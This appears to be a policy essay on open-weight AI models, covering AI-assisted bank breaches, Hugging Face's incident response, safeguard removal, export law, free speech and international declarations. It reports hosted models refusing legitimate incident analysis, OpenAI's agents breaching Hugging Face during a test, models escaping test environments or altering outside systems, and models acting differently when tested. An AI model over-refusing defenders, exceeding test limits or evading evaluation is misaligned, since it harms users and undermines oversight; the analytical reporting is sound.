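Besides tests of what attackers might do with an open model, the breaches of South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 show what at least one attacker did. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Worried customers may then have moved their money. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days, though some of that money may have moved for other reasons.

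The security company CrowdStrike investigated the campaign and concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source program from China that lets a language model probe networks for weaknesses. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 in other sessions, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups for selling the stolen data.

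The House committees call the breaches an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The evidence does not fully support this, because it is unclear whether the published weights made any difference. Coker's account does not establish whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the DeepSeek model or called it over the internet. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, publishing the weights was irrelevant to these breaches, and DeepSeek could have noticed the requests and closed the attacker's account. DeepSeek could have done neither if the attacker ran a private copy.

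It's also possible that a closed model would have worked just as well. The attacker had access to two closed models and used one alongside the Chinese models, which suggests that b in the formula, the harm that would have happened anyway, was not small. However, the attacker chose DeepSeek for most of the hacking and Claude for the sales research. The attacker may have expected Claude to refuse or report the hacking, or may simply have wanted a cheaper model for most of the work.

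As far as outsiders can tell, the targets were not especially difficult either. At one bank the attacker got into a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another into a system that supports employees' mobile work. V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper line of models. An attack that a cheap model can carry out is weak evidence about the danger of publishing a frontier model, and keeping the best models closed would not have prevented it.

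Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second case, in which a spying group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Both cases are good evidence that AI agents help attackers, but weak evidence that attackers needed published weights.

### How an open model helped Hugging Face

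South Korean officials responded to the breaches partly by considering whether to loosen the "network separation" rules that keep banks' internal networks apart from outside ones. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, explains that the aim was to let banks use AI for defence. Network separation makes it hard for a bank to use a model that runs on somebody else's computers, but the bank might avoid part of this problem by running a model itself.

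Hugging Face had discovered this advantage in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they gained administrator control over parts of those systems and could have changed the company's private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

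Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm, and investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had to show the models real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish people studying an attack from people preparing one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

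Published weights clearly helped a defender in this case, but how much worse Hugging Face would have done without them is less clear. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which relaxes refusals for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, a closed model might have done the same work. However, a company has to apply in advance and would still have to send its logs to the provider. Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it, so it might have sent the evidence to OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

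Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it has engineers and hardware that a small hospital lacks. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had complained that defenders could not use Mythos while attackers could run GLM-5.2 unobserved, and expected a black market in access to open models. Saxe's argument implies that open models help attackers, but also that restricting closed ones hurts defenders. Anthropic or OpenAI could address the second problem without anyone publishing more weights, by admitting more defenders to their vetted programmes.

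Another argument is that restrictions have come too late. Lawfare agrees with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. This is probably true of abilities that open models already have. It is less true of the newest abilities, because the partners in Project Glasswing had months to look for flaws before attackers had a comparable open model.

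### Research that needs weights

Defenders also benefit from research, and some of it requires a model's weights. Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. They also need the same version of a model to repeat an experiment, and companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues also mention studies in which a model has to imitate people's worst behaviour online, which the safeguards on most closed models would prevent. AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but says some of its own safety research depends on them.

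Most of this work requires only that researchers have the weights. A developer could give them to a few hundred approved laboratories, but it would decide who may study its product and could refuse a critic. Older or smaller open models would be enough for many other projects, so the benefit to research is a better argument for publishing some models than for publishing the most dangerous ones.

### Making open weights safer

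Developers could release weights with much less risk if safeguards could not be removed after publication. Trained refusals can be removed, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models scored much lower on tests of that subject and no lower on tests of unrelated ones. They also resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also more than 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of the missing information.

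Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can remove texts about dangerous viruses without making its model worse at writing code or contracts. But a model needs mostly the same knowledge to find security flaws as it does to program well, and few customers would want a model without that knowledge.

In the July statement, Amodei suggested another approach, "modular training". Such methods aim to gather dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publishing the rest. In principle, a company could then give the full model to vetted laboratories and the reduced one to everybody else, without training two models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried a related method on very small models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Restoring the removed knowledge took several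 times as much retraining as it did with an older method of making models forget. That would make misuse harder, but several times a small amount of retraining can still be a small amount. Anyone who proposes to rely on these methods should first show that they work on a frontier-size model, against attackers with a realistic budget.

Worst-case testing gives a developer a better idea of what it is about to publish, though it doesn't make the model safer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The versions that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous in biology and hacking still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "high" level of danger. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. The test measured marginal risk,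 which few developers have attempted. But it compared abilities rather than harm, and o3 had safeguards that the altered versions of gpt-oss lacked.

### Why biology may need a different answer

Most of the evidence so far concerns hacking, and AISI warns against applying its estimate of the gap to other abilities. Even if the gap were the same in biology, it would give less protection if Amodei is right that defences against a virus develop slowly. In the invented example, if defenders could close only 1% of the remaining weaknesses each month, 96% would be left after four months and 89% after a year. A longer delay would hardly help unless governments used it to build up defences such as vaccine factories and disease monitoring.

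The defenders who benefit from open weights also differ between software and biology. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so no vetting programme can admit all the defenders. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines or study dangerous viruses, and governments already know many of them. Staged access could therefore reach a larger share of defenders in biology than in software.

It is less certain how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little more help in planning a biological attack than the internet did. They also thought access to information might not be the main obstacle. But the two studies tested much weaker models than today's. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report says models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and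 biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Help with troubleshooting is closer to the practical skill that attackers are thought to lack.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. AISI estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap is similar in biology, open models reached the level of those 2025 models some time in 2026, without lasting safeguards. This doesn't prove that anyone can build a weapon with them, because the companies were responding to uncertainty. But closed developers thought that uncertainty justified safeguards, and the same uncertainty remains when weights are published, with much weaker safeguards.

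In hacking, published weights help defenders, and the net effect could be either protective or harmful. For the most capable models in biology, the possible harm is much greater, and most of the benefits are available without publishing the weights. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology, even though the evidence of actual harm is much stronger in hacking.

### Measurements that would settle the question

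Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Better measurements would make the dilemma less severe, and most of those missing are fairly easy to describe:

- How attackers obtain their models. Reports on AI-assisted attacks should say whether the attacker used downloaded weights, a hosting company or the developer's own service, and whether any closed model refused to help. In the South Korean case, these facts would have gone a long way towards showing whether the weights mattered.
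- What attackers can get from closed models. Testers should compare an open model without its safeguards to a closed model with its safeguards on, using attackers of equal skill and budget. A comparison of the two models' raw abilities probably understates what an open release adds.
- How fast defenders repair flaws. Anthropic has counted the flaws that its partners found. The share of affected systems that their owners have actually repaired, month by month, would show how much protection a delay buys.
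- How many defenders depend on open weights. Hugging Face is one case. A survey of security teams could establish how often hosted models refuse legitimate work, how often a local model solves the problem, and whether vetted access would have solved it as well.
- How much models help novices in biology. Researchers could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. One group would use an open model, another a closed model with safeguards, and a third only the internet. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of publishing the weights. The third would show how much either model adds to a search engine.
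- How long safeguards last. Independent testers should try to restore the dangerous knowledge that a developer claims to have removed, and report the cost. They should repeat the test after release, because methods of attack improve while the published weights stay the same.

Tests will become less reliable if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues say this behavior has become more common. Records of real attacks and repairs do not have this weakness, but they are available only after a developer has published the weights.

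## Whether rules can reach a model after its weights are published

By the time a government concludes that a model is too dangerous, thousands of people may already have downloaded it. Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that a ban would then be worse than useless. He says people around the world share new weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from downloading them, but not criminals abroad. An article in Just Security similarly predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective".

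Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) compares Peng's claim to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. MacCarthy considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test open and closed models alike and outlaw those that fail. His earlier *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory tests as any others. He says anyone who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both.

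Rules cannot reliably keep published weights from an attacker, who can get them from a friend, a foreign website or a file-sharing network and run a small model at home. Guns are a poor comparison because somebody has to make and deliver each one, while a single surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. Copyright is a closer comparison, since pirated software is easy to find but most large companies still pay for theirs.

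Whether a ban that some people evade is better than none depends on who obeys it. In the invented example used earlier to estimate marginal risk, criminals with an open model break into 10% of the systems that still have serious flaws. Suppose defenders use the same model to repair half of those systems first, which cuts the figure to 5%. If every defender obeyed a ban and had no substitute for the model, the ban would have to halve the criminals' success to avoid making things worse. If hardly any defenders needed the model, a ban that stopped one criminal in ten would do some good. Peng's objection is therefore strongest for hacking and weaker for biology, where few defenders need published weights. Even in biology, though, one attacker who evaded the ban could do enormous damage.

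### Points of control between upload and use

Suppose Plover, the medical and security model from the earlier example, fails an official test after the company published its weights. The government could act at several points.

| Point of control | What a rule could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require tests and records before release, and warnings and corrected versions afterwards | Copies already downloaded; foreign developers with no business in the country |
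| Hosting site | Order the site to delete Plover and the versions derived from it | Private copies, foreign sites, file-sharing networks and disguised versions |
| Cloud provider | Forbid it to sell access to Plover | Customers who load Plover onto rented machines themselves; foreign providers |
| Chips | Limit the computing power available for training successors and running the largest models | The existing weights; small models; chips made elsewhere |
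| Business user | Forbid the use of Plover, or require tests and human checks | Criminals; firms that do not know Plover is inside a product they bought |
| Public purchaser | Refuse products built on Plover | Everyone who does not sell to the government |

Rules for a developer are strongest before it publishes a model's weights, while it still controls every copy. MacCarthy sees no reason to excuse a developer from testing because it plans to publish the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, for instance, altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor.

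Some critics think such tests are pointless because users can strip out a model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a closed developer can watch for both and close the user's account. A better reply is that testers can strip the safeguards before they test the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

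Foreign developers are harder to reach. MacCarthy would require developers of both open and closed models to comply with American safety rules in order to access the American market. That would give the government some influence over Moonshot, because its licence for Kimi K3 lets it charge large hosting firms. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States would have much less to lose.

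A hosting site can quickly delete a file it recognises. But if someone changes a few of Plover's billions of weights, the file no longer matches the original, even though the model works much as before. The site would then have to rely on names, complaints or tests of how each model behaves, which is a lot of work when a popular model has more than 100,000 modified versions.

Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, such as K3, which few organisations can run on their own machines. A provider can easily stop offering K3 as a ready-made service. But to find out whether a customer had loaded it onto rented machines, the provider would have to inspect private work that hospitals and banks expect it to leave alone. If it checked only very large rentals, it would miss the smaller, cheaper models that are enough for many attacks, as in the South Korean bank breaches.

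Chip controls do more to limit future models than those already published. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive open-weight models because developers can also improve their methods. Just Security argued in August 2026 that such controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) is more hopeful, but only about controls at the right chokepoints.

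Businesses and public bodies are the most likely to obey, since they have auditors, insurers and reputations. Peng would object that a ban therefore mainly restricts legitimate users. He has a point about misuse, and a ban could also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. But his objection does not apply to accidents. If a hospital has to stop using Plover, its patients no longer risk the wrong dose, whatever the criminal gang does with its own copy. MacCarthy bases his case for regulation partly on such ordinary use. He also points out that K3 escaped from a test environment, much as closed models have.

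Even without a ban, a government could require companies that sell to it to name the models inside their products and show test results. Some suppliers would probably find it cheaper to sell the same product to everyone, which would extend the effect to buyers outside the public sector.

### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules on exporting technology, the Export Administration Regulations. These rules do not cover unclassified technology or software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Publishing includes posting something on a public website, putting it in a public library or presenting it at an open conference.

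Publishing does not need a licence either. An older set of official answers, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, gives the example of a scientist sending a paper about a controlled technology to a foreign journal. The scientist needs no licence because the journal will make the results public.

Oddly, the government can require an export licence if a company sends its model weights to thirty vetted laboratories abroad, but not if it posts the same weights for the whole world, because the exemption covers only published material. A model might also fall outside the exemption if the company's licence terms restrict who may pass the weights on, though the regulation does not mention model weights.

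The exemption has two exceptions, one for some published encryption software and one for files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to add a third for dangerous model weights. The gun exception is the closer precedent because it covers files that let a machine do something dangerous without much skill from the user.

Even then, export law would mostly cover models that leave the United States, while K3 and GLM-5.3 came from China. A presidential order on technology from foreign adversaries was designed for imports and might fit better. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, explains that the import order rests on an emergency powers law that protects "informational materials". A ban under that law would probably lead to a court case about whether weights qualify.

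### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS once controlled model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In the rule's opening, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with less than half of that. The rule also covered some models trained abroad in data centres with controlled American chips, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

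The rule exempted published weights, however capable the model. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The exemption also followed the older principle about published information, and it suited the rule's purpose of keeping foreign adversaries from obtaining weights they could not otherwise get. For example, approved data centres abroad had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines, which would be pointless for weights that anyone can download.

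BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models with each better open release. After K3, they would have covered only the few closed models still ahead of it.

The rule also gave cloud companies duties, but only for training. Providers were supposed to ask customers from most foreign countries whether they meant to export any controlled model the provider helped them train. The rule did not prohibit renting out computers to run a finished model. BIS would have restricted that abroad only if the United States had adopted equivalent limits at home.

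On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not taken the formal steps to repeal it. Miller Chevalier (2026) described the same position in mid-2026, though many accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, say that the rule is gone. Unless BIS formally repeals it, a future administration might be able to enforce the rule without writing a new one, but this would still not affect published weights.

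In place of the rule, BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). It also warned of penalties for letting American AI chips be used to train or run Chinese models. American companies have nevertheless widely adopted Chinese open models, MacCarthy notes. BIS also promised a replacement rule, but a draft rule on AI hardware disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

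### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights will face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The argument dates from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission for both. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, was speech too. It later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they did. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though it has been very influential.

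In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protected encryption source code. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a third accepted that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) thinks these cases, often summarised as "code is speech", show only that code can be speech.

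Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because people use them to make machines do things and hardly ever to communicate with each other. Unlike source code, which programmers can read, billions of weights are unreadable even to experts. Researchers can learn from weights by studying them, but as the legal scholar Orin Kerr noted, people can also learn a lot about how a padlock works by taking it apart, and that does not make selling padlocks a form of speech. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors disagreed about whether California's vetoed bill was good policy but agreed that the free speech objection to it was "quite weak".

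Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, points out that weights are data, not instructions. A language model's weights condense a huge collection of writing, which the developer used judgement to choose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court confirmed that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself protected. Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read raw weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either.

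If Paradis is right, courts should apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under the more lenient test that courts often apply to instructions, the interest need only be substantial and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction must go no further than necessary. Paradis accepts that governments sometimes pass even the strict test in national security cases. He also limits his argument to language models, so a specialised model of protein folding would have only the protection scientific data generally receive.

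Paradis makes a good case that choosing training data can be expressive, but a safety rule may not target those choices. A law against models trained on Fox News would, but a law that requires testing whether models help with hacking would apply regardless of the opinions a model reflects. A critic could reply that tests for biological danger concern what a model tells people. *Corley* suggests that the government could win even if weights are speech, at least where a rule addresses what they do.

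Rozenshtein also concedes that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all. In 2024 he thought this mattered little, because most people used closed or hosted models. It would matter more to users who cannot use a hosted service, such as hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records outside.

Because the courts have not settled the question, Vagle recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) had likewise told the government that it might need to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment. Such protections could resemble those in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban, and allow a prompt judicial decision. A similar scheme for model weights would need a precise threshold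 for which models require a licence, a deadline for the tests, and a fast appeal at which the government has to prove the danger. These protections would also help small developers, for whom a long delay could be as bad as a refusal. But a model might be released because the testers ran out of time.

### Licence terms and labels of origin

The evidence on use policies suggests that licence terms do little to restrain criminals, but they can influence companies that have something to lose. Moonshot could use its agreements with large hosting firms to make them screen their users or replace a faulty version of K3. A developer has far less influence under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, because it cannot revoke the permission it has given. A hospital could lawfully keep using a faulty model even if the developer wanted it replaced.

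A country-of-origin label could help a buyer who worries about a foreign supplier, but the buyer would learn little from the country alone. Suppose an American company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a hospital runs the result in its own building. The model is partly Chinese, but no patient data go to China. Another hospital might buy an American firm's app that sends users' questions to a server abroad. A useful label would therefore list the developer of the original model, everyone who has changed it, and the place where it runs, though it would not show whether the model was safe.

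Labels are also easy to remove from a file. A developer can add a digital signature, which lets users check that their copy matches the one the developer published. But if the signature is missing, users cannot tell where the file came from. Labelling rules would work best where a known seller has a contract with a buyer who can demand the information, as in public purchasing.

### Aims within reach

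No rule can recall a published model, because a government cannot find every copy or confirm that none remain. A ban can remove the model from the main websites and cloud services and keep it out of most lawful products. This would slow adoption, reduce accidents and deter some casual misuse, but it would do little to hinder a capable attacker.

Governments can do more before release. They can require a domestic developer to test its model, keep records and wait for a decision, if the scheme survives in court. The larger gap is in regulating developers abroad. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical dangers that threaten both countries, and he notes that the two governments already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. But police can arrest the people who run a scam centre years after it opens, while an agreement on dangerous models would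 have to work before developers in either country published the weights.

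## How international declarations combine the principles

Since 2019, governments have issued a series of joint texts on AI that call for openness, safety, trust and accountability in different combinations. The texts are not legally binding and much of their wording is vague, but they record what states with very different policies could agree on.

The oldest of these declarations is the OECD Recommendation, which contains five principles for AI and five recommendations to governments. The OECD adopted it in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

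Four more came from a series of summits that Britain began in 2023. The AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park produced the Bletchley Declaration. The AI Seoul Summit (2024) produced a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The Paris statement came from the AI Action Summit (2025), and the New Delhi Declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026). The digital ministers of APEC (2026), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, issued the sixth text, the Chengdu Statement, in July 2026. APEC's 21 members include the United States, China and Russia.

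### Six texts compared

| Text | Openness | Safety | Trust | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Minor: governments should consider investing in open-source tools and open datasets | One of five principles | Part of the overall aim | One of five principles |
| Bletchley (2023) | No mention of open source | The main subject | Public trust, as an aim | Encouraged, mainly for risky capabilities |
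| Seoul (2024) | No mention of open source; ministers want wider access to AI resources | One of three goals | Only in general phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" | In the ministers' statement but not the leaders' |
| Paris (2025) | Prominent: a focus on open models, subject to national rules | In a list of qualities and one short paragraph | In the same list and paragraph | No mention |
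| New Delhi (2026) | Open-source applications can help, "where appropriate" | No mention by name; security instead | Prominent: shares a section with security | No mention |
| Chengdu (2026) | Prominent: support for open source, on a security condition | The word "safe" appears once; much more on security | Prominent: a section on a "trusted digital environment" | One clause, addressed to industry |

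The emphasis has moved from safety towards openness. At Bletchley, governments wrote mainly about the most capable models. They feared misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, which published weights would make harder to prevent, but they did not mention open source. In Seoul, ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase that could cover open-weight models but also closed chatbots that anyone can use.

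By 2026 the signatories preferred to write about security, which is only part of safety. A developer can fully protect a model against tampering, and the published model can still help a user make a weapon.

The declarations are weakest on accountability. At Bletchley, governments gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be accountable for their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The APEC ministers encouraged industry to "enhance accountability", but did not say who would check companies or what companies would have to explain.

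| Text | Legal force | Who supported it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | None, but a political commitment | 38 members and eight other countries by December 2023 | China |
| Bletchley | None | 28 countries, including the US, the UK and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia |
| Seoul | None | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
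| Paris | None | 58 countries, including China, with the EU and the African Union Commission | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi | None; expressly voluntary | 87 countries, including the US, the UK, China and Russia, with the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers |
| Chengdu | None; members are only "encouraged" | APEC's ministers as a group | The UK and the EU, which are not members |

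The New Delhi figures come from the official list. CADE later counted 91 endorsements in all (*AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026).

### How the drafters made agreement possible

The simplest way to combine the principles is to list them without ranking them. OECD governments described their five principles as "complementary" and asked readers to consider them as a whole. In Seoul, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

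Many systems can have all of these qualities, but the list gives no guidance for one that cannot. The OECD Recommendation, for example, supports investment in open-source tools but also calls for ways to decommission harmful systems, which nobody can fully provide once a model's weights are public. It avoids the contradiction by calling for such mechanisms only "as appropriate".

Declarations also attach conditions to openness. In Paris, the signatories favoured open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", so a state would comply whether it subsidised open models or forbade them. In New Delhi, the signatories wrote that open-source approaches could help spread AI "where appropriate", but did not identify who would decide what was appropriate. They also referred to open-source "applications", not models. An open-source application can run on a closed model, so a government could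 endorse this sentence without approving of published weights.

Making every measure voluntary removes most of the remaining objections. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the few pages of the New Delhi Declaration. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new initiatives rather than promise to join them. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so diplomats had settled this cautious wording before the summit began.

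Voluntary texts still differ in strength. The OECD expects governments that adhere to its Recommendation to do their best to carry it out, and it reviews their progress. EU governments approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

### Paragraph 15 of the Chengdu Statement

The APEC ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and four days before it published the weights. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired the meeting. In paragraph 15 of their statement, the ministers noted the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" in digital innovation. They encouraged governments to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. They also encouraged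 cooperation with open-source communities.

The paragraph accommodates both governments that want more open models and governments that fear them. The security condition limits which models governments are encouraged to support, but the ministers did not ask anyone to restrict the others.

The word "trusted", unlike "trustworthy", means only that people trust a model, perhaps mistakenly. The ministers did not specify whose trust counts. If users' trust is enough, Alibaba's Qwen models might qualify on popularity alone. A government, however, might give more weight to the developer's nationality than to the model's quality. In the dispute over 5G networks, for example, American officials called suppliers "trusted" only if they thought a hostile state could not control them. A Chinese developer could not meet that standard by testing its model more thoroughly.

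Under a more useful reading, a developer would give outsiders reasons to trust it. It could identify itself, document the sources of its training data, let independent experts check its tests, and keep a public record of faults and corrections. But this is only one possible reading, and the word "trusted" may not have mattered much to the ministers' governments. The next day, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) repeated the security condition but left out the reference to trusted approaches.

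"Strong security assurance" is more specific. In computer security, assurance means grounds for confidence that a system meets its security requirements, so a developer would need evidence such as tests or audits. It is less clear what the evidence should cover, but on a narrow reading the developer would have to show that nobody had tampered with the model. It could control who can change the training data and code, look for hidden back doors, sign the published files, and warn users about flaws it finds later. A competent company can do all of this for an open-weight model.

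On a broader reading, the assurance would also cover misuse, and the developer would need a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It might also have to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, which no developer has yet shown for an open-weight frontier model.

The choice between these readings would decide many real cases. Plover, the invented medical and security model, would pass the narrow test if its maker signed the files and guarded its training computers, even though a criminal gang could still use the model to break into networks. It would probably fail the broad test. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is harder to place. Zhipu did security work before release, but Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards in most of their attempts. Governments could cite paragraph 15 to call this assurance either strong or weak.

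The words "and deployment" are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer does not run most of the copies. A hospital that installs Plover decides who can log in, whether to install corrections, and what other systems the model can reach. The ministers may have meant the hospital to provide assurance for its own installation, but then the same model could deserve support at one hospital and not at another, and the developer could do little about it. If they meant the developer to provide assurance for every copy, no open-weight model could qualify.

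The ministers also did not say who should judge the evidence, whether a more capable model needs more of it, or whether "support" means money, public contracts or leaving developers alone. "Open-source models" might include any model with downloadable weights, or only those that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which would exclude K3 because of its licence terms. A government could therefore cite the paragraph to justify either funding an open model or refusing to.

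### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

The United States had supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, but under President Trump it did not sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, but a government spokesperson gave different reasons, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed without the two countries.

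The hosts had already softened the passage on governance. In a draft dated 7 February, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants said they had worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only took note of discussions in other forums. Both versions included a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance, as the UN General Assembly had proposed. A year later, the New Delhi drafters left out that commitment and much else.

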